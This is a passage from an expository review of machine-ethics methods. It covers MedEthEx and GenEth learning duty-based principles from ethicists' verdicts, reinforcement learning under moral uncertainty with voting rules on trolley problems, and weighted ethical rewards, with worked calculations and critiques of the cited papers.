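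Tessier and Saurel later planned to develop the model as an aid to human judgment. ONERA's *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, a proposal for a doctoral thesis under their supervision, would add more ethical theories and generate justifications for their verdicts. These justifications are for the designer of a fully autonomous robot or, where a human shares control, for its operator. According to the proposal, they are particularly necessary when theories disagree about one decision, or when one theory gives several decisions the same verdict. Both situations occur in the drone dilemma. The proposal also includes experiments in which participants would act as robot operators.

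## MedEthEx and GenEth: learning a principle from the verdicts of ethicists

The designers of the drone model had to decide themselves how to weigh lives against ammunition factories. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead automate backward search by asking ethicists for verdicts on particular cases and having a program look for a principle that yields those verdicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which applies this method to one medical dilemma. GenEth later extended it to other subjects.

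The team had started in the forward direction with Jeremy, a program that carries out Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian arithmetic. It rates each person's pleasure from −2 to 2, multiplies each rating by a likelihood and adds the results. They moved on because utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five, which conflicts with ethicists' intuitions.

### Duties that can give way

A prima facie duty is one that holds unless another duty outweighs it. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven in 1930: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. When two duties conflict, Ross leaves the decision to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people can then justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty that supports it matters most. They want a stated principle that settles such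 conflicts.

MedEthEx uses three duties from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics by Beauchamp and Childress: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. In the dilemma it addresses, a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and decides free of external pressures such as lack of money and internal ones such as pain or irrational fear.

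Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the fullest satisfaction. If the refusal will probably lead to severe harm that treatment could prevent, accepting it scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores 2. Beneficence is scored the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if the worker believes it is not. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

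The team trained the program on four of them, taking the verdicts from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The table lists scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | accept | −4, −4, 3 |
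| 2. A patient believes a false rumour and refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, convinced that he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4. A patient, apparently depressed, refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | try again | 0, 4, −2 |

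### From four verdicts to a rule

Inductive logic programming is a machine learning technique that finds logical rules that fit a set of examples. The four sets of differences in the table are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs and gives four negative examples, such as (4, 4, −3) from case 1. The rule consists of clauses that each set a minimum for each of the three differences. One action is preferable to another if at least one clause holds.

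The search goes from general to specific:

1. Start with a clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest possible difference. Every example satisfies it, including the negative ones.
2. Raise the minimums until no negative example satisfies the clause.
3. If this also shuts out a positive example, add a new clause for that example and repeat.

In case 1, for instance, the autonomy difference is 3, and no negative example has more than 2. Requiring at least 3 therefore excludes all the negative examples, but it also excludes cases 2, 3 and 4, which need clauses of their own. Writing N, B and A for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and leaving out minimums of −4, the published rule is:

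- A ≥ 3, or
- N ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1, or
- N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2, or
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

The principle, as Anderson and colleagues state it, is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it involves any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

A case from Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, shows how the rule applies outside the training set. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, and the complications it would prevent are unlikely to be severe. Accepting the refusal scores (−1, −1, 2) and trying again to persuade the patient scores (1, 1, −1), so the differences in favour of accepting are (−2, −2, 3). The first clause holds, and the worker should accept. The differences in favour of trying again are (2, 2, −3), which satisfy no clause because every clause requires a difference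 of at least −2 on autonomy. If the patient had refused because of a false rumour, accepting would score only 1 on autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again would then be (2, 2, −2), which satisfy the third clause, so the worker should try again.

### Could a ranking or a weighting do the same?

None of the 13 ways to rank three values in MARS gives all four training verdicts under its Additive Model. Autonomy always favours accepting, so a ranking with autonomy alone at the top never recommends trying again and gets cases 3 and 4 wrong. Every other ranking gets case 1 wrong, because its top layer favours trying again in that case.

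Anderson and colleagues say that weights for the duties are not expressive enough either, and cases 1 and 3 prove it. If the weights are *n*, *b* and *a*, all positive, case 1 requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*n* + *b*), so *a* must be greater than *n* + *b*. Case 3 requires *a* to be less than *n* + *b*, so no set of weights satisfies both cases.

However, the proof depends on the scores. A new calculation shows that if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the same verdict as MedEthEx in all 18 cases. Even if ethicists agreed on every verdict, that wouldn't settle whether the duties combine by simple addition, because the answer also depends on how far apart the modeller scores the two kinds of refusal.

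### Three rules that fit the four verdicts

There are 262,144 ways to assign one of two verdicts to each of 18 cases, and 16,384 of them agree with the four training verdicts. The form of the rule eliminates nearly all of these, because a clause that holds for some differences also holds for any larger ones. The worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when severe harm and a great benefit are at stake, so the worker should accept in all nine cases with such a refusal. Similar reasoning determines the verdict in seven of the other nine.

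In the remaining two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm in one case and severe harm in the other, but the treatment would not otherwise improve the patient's life. For example, a patient might believe a false rumour and refuse a drug that does nothing except prevent strokes. The four verdicts are compatible with trying again in both cases, only when the harm is severe, or in neither.

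MedEthEx recommends trying again in both. Its third clause sets no minimum for beneficence, although case 3 would still satisfy the clause if it required B ≥ 1. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions of the cases would fit and that their implementation is biased towards clauses that constrain as few duties as possible.

The choice affects what Anderson and Anderson can claim about ethics. They take the learned rule as support for Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence weigh more than violations of beneficence. But under the rule that accepts the refusal in both open cases, the loss of a great benefit justifies trying again and the risk of severe harm does not, which would suggest that beneficence weighs more. That rule is also implausible, and their ethicist presumably rejects it, since they report that MedEthEx gives the correct answer in all 14 untrained cases.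 The support for Ross then comes from the ethicist's view of the two open cases, because the four training verdicts are neutral on which duty weighs more.

### What GenEth generalises

MedEthEx began with the dilemma, the list of duties and the scale already fixed. GenEth, described as a general ethical dilemma analyser (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts without any of these. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time, stating which features matter in each and which action is better. The program infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the better action and a duty to minimise any feature present in the worse one.

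Contradictions between verdicts make the list of duties grow. If two cases have identical scores, an action can't be right in one and wrong in the other. When the ethicist stands by both verdicts, either one case has a feature that nobody has entered yet, or the scale has too few degrees.

The worked example asks when a car's automated system should take control from the driver. Anderson and Anderson use six cases:

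1. The driver changes into a clear lane to avoid an object. The system should not take control.
2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. It should.
3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. It should not.
4. The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, but a vehicle close behind would run into the car. It should.
5. The driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason. It should.
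6. The driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked. It should.

The first case needs only a clause about the driver's autonomy. The third introduces two new features, the speed limit and the prevention of imminent harm to people, and the fourth widens the scales for harm and collisions from ±1 to ±2. After all six cases, the program prefers an action if any of these clauses holds:

- it is better at staying in lane
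- it is better at preventing collisions
- it is better at preventing harm to people
- it is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm
- it is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm

The rule fits all six cases, but new calculations show that its verdicts on other cases depend on how the program chooses among rules that fit. Suppose that mildly exceeding the speed limit scores −1 for speed, half as much as greatly exceeding it. Taking control from a mild speeder is then 2 points better on speed and equal on harm, so the fourth clause holds and the car takes over. If the fourth clause instead required a gain of at least 3 points on speed and the fifth allowed a loss of up to 3, the rule would still fit all six cases but would leave the driver in control.

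A variation on case 6 has a more disturbing result. Suppose the system could avoid the person only by swerving out of its lane. The third clause favours taking control because that better prevents harm, but the first clause favours leaving the driver in control because that better keeps the car in its lane. Each action is then preferable to the other, and GenEth would treat them as equally preferable, although leaving the driver in control kills or injures somebody.

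Anderson and Anderson say that a principle drawn from so few cases cannot cover every interaction between the duties, and that more cases would refine it. Adding the swerving case with the obvious verdict would force the program to put a condition about harm into the first clause, but someone has to think of that case before it can be added.

### Testing the principles on ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which checks how often an ethicist and the system choose the same action. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: reminding patients to take medication, the treatment refusals from MedEthEx, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 responses, about 88 per cent. A majority agreed with the system on every question, and all five agreed with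 it on 17.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 of the 28 questions, for a total of 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, where the program already had the answer. Agreement on those shows that outside ethicists share the team's verdicts, but only the new cases can show whether the learned principles generalise. Anderson and Anderson do not give a separate percentage for the new cases.

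They expect that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve the result. It probably would, but a question that draws attention to the model's features no longer tests whether ethicists would pick out those features themselves.

The most contested subject was treatment refusal, the dilemma on which Anderson and Anderson had built MedEthEx. In 2009, they explained that they started with medical ethics partly because it has more consensus than other areas. In 2014, they commented that a subject as sensitive as treatment refusal is less suitable for autonomous systems anyway.

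### When the experts disagree or are wrong

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) mainly criticize the reliance on experts. They argue that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much better than anyone else's. The second claim has weak support, since they concede in a footnote that the research they cite mostly concerns whether ethicists act on their own beliefs. They propose replacing expert verdicts with rules derived from a version of Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same reasons.

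Anderson and Anderson would keep machines out of areas where people disagree about ethics, though they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. They add that describing a disputed case in terms of features and degrees might resolve the dispute, and would at least show what it is about. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they call it unfair to reject machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas, when many of a care robot's decisions are not matters of life and death.

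Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype, a small robot called Nao, that takes instructions about a patient's medication, including how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The scores for its actions change as time passes, and the robot uses a learned principle to select the best action. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a simulated version chooses among six actions, including charging itself, reminding the patient and notifying an overseer.

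Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to act, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Even the care robot faces this problem. If the experts disagree about whether to report a refusal to a nurse, the robot must still either report it or stay silent. Restricting the robot to uncontroversial tasks makes such cases rarer, but its designers can't foresee all of them.

Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring of autonomy. They imagine a company that gets a manager wrongly imprisoned for fraud to raise its share price, which benefits ten thousand people by 1 point each. To forbid this, they say, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. That would follow if the system added up scores, but a learned rule doesn't have to. The first clause in MedEthEx protects a fully autonomous refusal regardless of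 the scores on the other two duties. The objection still partly applies to the encoding, since Anderson and colleagues combine intensity, duration and the number of people affected into a single score for each duty.

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, whose test for double effect was discussed with HERA, doubt that a machine can learn ethics from examples. Their position, presented in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, is that ethical principles consist of explicit statements, which statistical machine learning cannot express, and that no computer can genuinely learn a principle such as double effect. GenEth avoids the first problem because its output is a set of explicit clauses. The second is harder to dismiss because the clauses only compare scores. They could reflect whether a harm is a means only if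 an ethicist had already worked that out and entered it as a feature.

### Duties and language models

The most recent project on the team's website, Machine Ethics, dates from 2022. Other researchers have since taken up parts of the method. *ApplE* (2025) argues that it is better to infer ethical conclusions from an explicit body of concepts than to learn them from data, because even large data sets contain bias. It also presents hybrid systems as promising, with explicit knowledge to constrain the machine and a learning component to keep up with changing norms.

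*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a language model to extract dilemmas from four classic books and write each one as a premise and two duties in logical notation. A solver then checks that the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. The solver confirms that the duties conflict as the model wrote them, a step that MedEthEx left to people. It does not learn from ethicists which duty should prevail.

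*Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) also compares language models' answers to real dilemmas with expert opinions, using answers from four non-experts as a baseline. The models generally came closer than the non-experts to the experts' wording and structure, but lacked the experts' nuance and originality. Similarity of wording is a different measure from the one GenEth's test used, since two essays can use much the same words and recommend opposite actions.

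## Reinforcement learning with weighted theories: where the decision changes

Anderson and colleagues rejected numerical weights because no set of weights could reproduce their ethicists' verdicts. But weights are usual in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, and training steers it towards the policy with the highest expected total reward. The standard methods need a single reward, so a designer with several objectives has to combine them into one number. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many projects add an ethical reward to an ordinary one such as profit or efficiency.

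### Credences and the exchange rate between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, train an agent that is uncertain which ethical theory is correct. The designer sets the agent's credence in each theory in advance, perhaps from a survey, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory gives every action a score, called its choiceworthiness, which replaces the reward.

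The simplest aggregation rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence, adds the results and takes the action with the highest total. In the trolley case, suppose utilitarianism scores −1 for each death, whoever causes it. Deontology scores −*k* for a death that the agent causes and 0 for deaths that it only allows. Let *c* be the credence in utilitarianism, so that 1 − *c* is the credence in deontology. With five people on the main track and one on the side track:

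- switching scores −*c* − *k*(1 − *c*)
- doing nothing scores −5*c*

The agent switches when 4*c* is greater than *k*(1 − *c*), which is when *c* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 4). Its credence in utilitarianism must therefore be above 0.5 if *k* is 4, and above 0.91 if *k* is 40. With *X* people on the main track, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + *X* − 1).

The value of *k* determines how many deaths under the utilitarian theory equal one violation under the deontological theory. An observer cannot infer *c* and *k* separately from the agent's choices. An agent with *c* = 0.5 and *k* = 4 is about as reluctant to switch as one with *c* = 0.91 and *k* = 40, although the first is undecided between the theories and the second is almost sure of utilitarianism. Anyone who solves for the credence that gives a chosen verdict therefore has to fix *k* first.

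Ecoffet and Lehman ran this comparison with *k* = 1 and *k* = 10. The formula gives a threshold for five people of 0.2 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. They argue that neither value is more correct, since utilitarian scores measure the number of people harmed and deontological scores measure something like how far the agent caused the harm. If the units have no common meaning, multiplying one theory's scores by ten leaves the theory unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the decision.

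They also mention the opposing view, that a common scale exists but is hard to find. Researchers could ask people for scores directly, or infer the scale from the actions people recommend under moral uncertainty. For example, if someone with equal credence in both theories becomes willing to switch at five people, their exchange rate is 4. Ranking theories in layers, as Kolker and colleagues do, avoids the need for an exchange rate between layers, but conflicts between theories in the same layer still need another rule.

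### Giving each theory a proportional say

Ecoffet and Lehman look for rules that make a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the units of its scores. Their two rules treat the theories as voters.

In Nash voting, every theory starts with the same voting budget and has its own neural network, which votes for or against the available actions. Larger votes use up more of the budget. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote in the way that gets the best results for its own theory. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no network could do better by changing only its own votes.

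If an episode contains a single trolley problem, the networks gain nothing by saving any of their budget, so both spend all of it on their preferred action. The theory with the higher credence then wins whether two people or ten are in danger. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried episodes with two trolley problems, in which the agent did not know at first how many people the second would endanger. The networks then saved some of their budget when the first problem had low stakes, so the number of people in danger began to affect the decision.

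Variance voting replaces these tactics with a fixed formula:

- total vote for an action = the sum, over all theories, of *C* × (*Q* − *μ*) / *σ*

*C* is the credence in the theory. *Q* is the total choiceworthiness that the theory assigns to taking the action and then following the agent's policy. *μ* is the average of *Q* over the available actions, and *σ* measures the spread of *Q* around that average.

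If we compute *σ* from a single choice between two options, the better option always gets 1 and the worse one −1. The agent then switches whenever *c* is above 0.5, whether *k* is 4 or 40. This solves the problem of units, but it also makes the number of people irrelevant, as long as there is more than one.

Ecoffet and Lehman make the stakes affect the decision again by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent encounters. In training, *X* varied evenly from 1 to 10. A new calculation, which treats each episode as one choice, puts the typical gap between the two utilitarian scores (the root mean square of *X* − 1) at about 5.2. The agent therefore switches when *c* exceeds 5.2/(5.2 + *X* − 1), a threshold of 0.57 for five people and 0.37 for ten.

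The formula no longer contains *k*, but the range of training cases has a similar effect. If *X* had varied from 1 to 100, the threshold for five people would have been about 0.93. A designer who uses variance voting still sets an exchange rate between the theories by choosing the training cases, even though they don't have to state one.

### How the decision changes in each trolley problem

The agents move around a small grid while the trolley advances one square at a time. In the classic problem, the agent can divert the trolley by standing on a switch when the trolley reaches the fork. Ecoffet and Lehman use *k* = 1 as the standard value there and add three variants:

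- **Double:** The agent can divert the trolley towards two people or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism scores pushing −1, diverting −2 and doing nothing −*X*. Deontology scores them −4, −1 and 0.
- **Doomsday:** The classic problem gains a third option that harms a very large number of people. Utilitarianism scores it −300 and deontology −10.
- **Guard:** The agent can push the large man only after lying to a guard.

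The paper plots its results but does not give numerical thresholds. The table gives new calculations from the published scores, with the same simplification as before. Each entry is the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent acts. Below the lowest entry, it does nothing.

| Variant | People at risk | Expected choiceworthiness | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 5 | switch 0.20 | switch 0.50 | switch 0.57 |
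| Classic | 10 | switch 0.10 | switch 0.50 | switch 0.37 |
| Double | 5 | switch 0.25, push 0.75 | push 0.50 | switch 0.31, push 0.80 |
| Double | 10 | switch 0.11, push 0.75 | push 0.50 | switch 0.14, push 0.80 |
| Doomsday | 5 | switch 0.20 | switch 0.50 | switch 0.89 |
| Doomsday | 10 | switch 0.10 | switch 0.50 | switch 0.78 |

In the double problem, diverting the trolley is a compromise that neither theory ranks first. Variance voting selects it over a wide range of credences, but Nash voting never does, apart from minor training artefacts. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that this was because each Nash network could predict the other's votes, which allowed the one with the higher credence to always outvote the other. They retrained the networks against an opponent that was sometimes deontology and sometimes an artificial theory that ranked pushing above diverting. The agent then chose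 the compromise in some cases.

The doomsday results are awkward for variance voting because an option the agent never takes raises the threshold for five people from 0.57 to 0.89. The doomsday score of −300 spreads the utilitarian scores so widely that the difference between one death and five counts for little. The designer could delete the option because both theories reject it, but that would fail if a third theory, with even a tiny credence, favoured it.

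Some flaw of this kind is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting rule cannot satisfy both of the following conditions unless a single voter dictates the result:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, the rule never chooses the worse one.
- Adding an option that loses never changes which of the others wins.

Variance voting meets the first condition but not the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets the second but not the first, though they have no proof. Expected choiceworthiness meets both because it assumes a common scale, which the voting rules do not.

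In the guard problem, the learning method can also change the decision. Suppose five people are on the track, and deontology scores the lie −1 and the push −4. Standard Q-learning calculates each theory's estimates as if that theory will also choose the next action. The utilitarian estimate for lying therefore includes the rescue, while the deontological estimate leaves out the push. If we combine these estimates by expected choiceworthiness, the agent lies when *c* is above 0.2 but pushes only when *c* is above 0.5. Between those values it lies to the guard and then lets the five die, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman observed this behaviour in many cases. They removed it, apart from a few errors near the thresholds, by training each theory's estimates on the action that the agent actually takes next.

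The decision can also depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favors switching, and 0.4 in deontology, which favors doing nothing. Each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote uses up an amount of budget equal to its square. The largest possible votes are then √0.6, or 0.77, for switching and √0.4, or 0.63, for doing nothing, so the agent switches. If the designer divides deontology into two versions with credences of 0.2 each, their combined vote is 2√0.2, or 0.89, and the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying the votes by the credences afterwards.

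Their experiments are best read as illustrations of these rules. They trained each agent only once, and Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable pattern. In unstable cases, they printed the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium. Variance voting was more stable, but they constructed an example in which it can never settle, because each of two policies produces a spread of scores that favours the other.

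### Credences that depend on the context

In the models described so far, an agent's credence in a theory is the same for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a robot should give less credence to a utilitarian score when it cannot reliably predict an action's consequences. In their example, a small firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can put out the fire in only one of two rooms, one containing an unconscious patient and the other containing insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. The robot has too little time and computing power to forecast the blockade well.

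Its initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin room, Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian score a reliability of 0.1. One of their rules multiplies the credence by the reliability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. A more cautious rule uses the lower of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The credences for the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

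Saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3. Under the cautious rule, the insulin gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the patient 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also do so without the adjustment, because the unadjusted totals are 0.6 and 1.2. The adjustment would change the decision if saving the patient scored 1 under deontology. The unadjusted totals would then be 0.6 for the insulin and 0.4 for the patient, so the robot would save the insulin. With the adjustment, the totals would be 0.2 and 0.4, so it would save the patient.

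When each action has its own credences, the robot can also choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Szabo and Modgil compare act utilitarianism with two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in ordinary situations and calculates consequences in new ones. Both theories rank the insulin above the patient: act utilitarianism scores them 1 and 0, and the two-level theory scores them 4 and 3. The credences in act utilitarianism and the two-level theory are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient.

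Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups reverses when the subgroups are combined. They cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments. The comparison is doubtful because an admission rate has a natural zero and a choiceworthiness score does not. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, it still ranks the insulin higher by the same margin, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the reversal disappears.

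The paper also proves that suitable contextual factors can produce any set of adjusted credences under either adjustment rule. Under expected choiceworthiness, a designer who chooses these factors freely can make an action win if any theory scores it higher than any other theory scores the alternative. As with the choice of ranking in MARS, the designer therefore needs a separate reason for each factor, such as a measurement of how often the robot's forecasts fail.

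### Solving for the ethical weight

In the systems above, the weights are meant to express what someone believes. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, instead fix the behaviour they want and solve for the weight that produces it. Their agent has an individual reward for its own task and two ethical rewards. The normative reward penalises violations of moral requirements, and the evaluative reward favours praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on both. The agent maximises:

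- individual reward + *w* × (normative reward + evaluative reward)

The search is for values of *w* at which the optimal policy is the ethical policy that performs best on the agent's own task. The paper proves that such a weight exists whenever there is an ethical policy, because a large enough *w* makes every unethical policy worse than an ethical one.

The researchers demonstrate the method on the Public Civility Game, in which garbage blocks the agent's way to its destination. The agent can throw the garbage aside, where it may hit another agent, or spend more time pushing it into a bin. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step before that, plus an ethical reward of 10 for using the bin and −10 for hitting the other agent.

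A policy can then be drawn as a point, with its expected individual value on one axis and its expected ethical value on the other. The convex hull contains the policies that are best for at least one positive weighting, which lie at the outer corners of the cloud of points. An existing algorithm can find these corners without listing every policy. In the game, there are three:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Best when *w* is |
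|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage anywhere | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Using the bin beats merely avoiding the other agent when 0.59 + 2.4*w* > 2.27, which means *w* must be above 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to use the bin.

A longer account, by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, simplifies the last step. Only the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical values matter. If their individual values are *V* and *V*′ and their ethical values are *E* and *E*′, with *E* the higher:

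- the minimum weight is (*V*′ − *V*) / (*E* − *E*′)

In this version of the game, the values are 0.59 and 1.43 for the agent's task and 0.24 and 0.12 for ethics, so the minimum weight is 0.84/0.12 = 7. The weight is ten times as large as before, but the agent learns the same behaviour. Most of the difference comes from the scale of the ethical rewards, so the weight alone does not measure how much importance the agent gives to civility.

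The paper seems to mix the two scales, since its section on the learning experiment gives a weight of 0.71. On the new scale, that weight would make throwing the garbage anywhere the best policy, at 4.32 against 0.76 for using the bin. The agent's ethical value settles at 2.4 in the experiment, which suggests that the researchers used the old rewards.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the method uses the minimum weight so that it interferes as little as possible with the agent's learning. The drawback is that this leaves only a narrow margin between policies. In the 2021 version, at a weight of 0.71, using the bin beats avoiding the other agent by only 0.024. If avoiding the other agent became 0.03 more valuable for the agent's own task, the agent would leave the garbage outside the bin. A designer who expects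 the environment to change should choose a larger weight.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to several values at once. Its example uses safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own objective), and the learned behaviour depends on how the designer orders them. The guarantee covers only the rewards the designer wrote, so if those rewards describe civility badly, the agent will still reliably learn to maximise them.

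### A compromise that no weighting selects

The convex hull leaves out some policies that a designer might reasonably want. Suppose two theories score three options as follows:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Neither A nor B is better than C under both theories, yet C never has the highest weighted total. If theory 1 has weight *w* and theory 2 has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 2*w* − 1 for A, 1 − 2*w* for B and −0.1 for C. The totals for A and B are opposites, so at least one of them is always 0 or more, which is higher than C's. A backward search over weights would therefore find no weighting that supports C, although C is the only option that neither theory strongly rejects.

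This can happen in Ecoffet and Lehman's double trolley problem, where the model treats *X* as a continuous quantity. When *X* is between 2 and about 2.33, pushing and doing nothing are each worse than diverting under one of the theories, but no credence makes diverting win. Variance voting has the same limit because it also adds up weighted scores. The problem doesn't affect the guarantee for the civility game, since the policy the method looks for is always on the hull.

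Other aggregation rules can select C. One is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest, which is C because its lowest score is −0.1 and the others' is −1. Another is to set a minimum score for each theory, such as −0.5, and reject any option that scores below it. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests thresholds of this kind for selecting policies that are good enough on each virtue.

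There is still an argument against C. Tossing a coin between A and B has an expected score of 0 under each theory, which is better than C's −0.1. This is a good reason to reject C if the agent will face the same choice many times and the results can balance out. It is a weaker reason if the choice happens only once, because either result of the toss scores −1 under one of the theories.

### Expected Moral Shortfall

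*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) also weights ethical theories, but in classifiers that learn from labelled examples instead of rewards. Its ethical judgement of an action, *EJ*, is a weighted sum of scores for the action's consequences, the agent's intention, and the principles the action upholds or violates. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* stand for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The suggested weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for a mainly consequentialist system and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for one based on the principles of bioethics.

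The choice between these sets of weights can reverse a judgement. If an action scores −0.5 for consequences, 0.8 for intention and 0.2 for principles, its overall score is −0.30 with the first set and 0.35 with the second.

Expected Moral Shortfall (EMS) adapts a measure of financial risk that averages the worst possible losses. It is meant to make a classifier avoid the morally worst cases, without changing its other decisions much. The published formula for *n* cases is:

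- EMS = min over *τ* of [*τ* + 1/(1 − *θ*) × (1/*n*) × Σ max(*τ* − *EJ*(*a*ᵢ), 0)]

Here *τ* is a threshold on the ethical judgement, and *θ* is supposed to be the share of worst cases to consider. The classifier minimises its usual prediction error plus a chosen weight times EMS.

The formula cannot be right as printed. The expression in brackets rises with *τ*, so it falls without limit as *τ* is lowered. The formula also divides by zero when *θ* is 1, a value used in the results. Putting a minus sign before the first *τ* and replacing 1/(1 − *θ*) with 1/*θ* fixes both problems. With judgements of −4, −2, 1 and 3 and *θ* = 0.5, the corrected formula gives 3, the average of the worst two with the sign reversed. It still does not show how the classifier's predictions affect *EJ*. If they don't affect it, EMS is a constant and cannot influence what the classifier learns.

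Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on 770 applications to graduate school and 32,582 applications for loans. They compared it with an ordinary neural network and with a hard override, which replaces the network's decision whenever the ethical judgement disagrees. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier identifies correctly. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Admissions: accuracy | Admissions: recall | Loans: accuracy | Loans: recall |
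|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 98.30 | 98.65 | 91.94 | 65.03 |
| EMS, *θ* = 0.05 | 97.38 | 95.50 | 91.03 | 62.98 |
| EMS, *θ* = 0.08 | 94.11 | 89.88 | 89.01 | 50.73 |
| EMS, *θ* = 1.0 | 58.16 | 28.08 | 79.46 | 10.41 |
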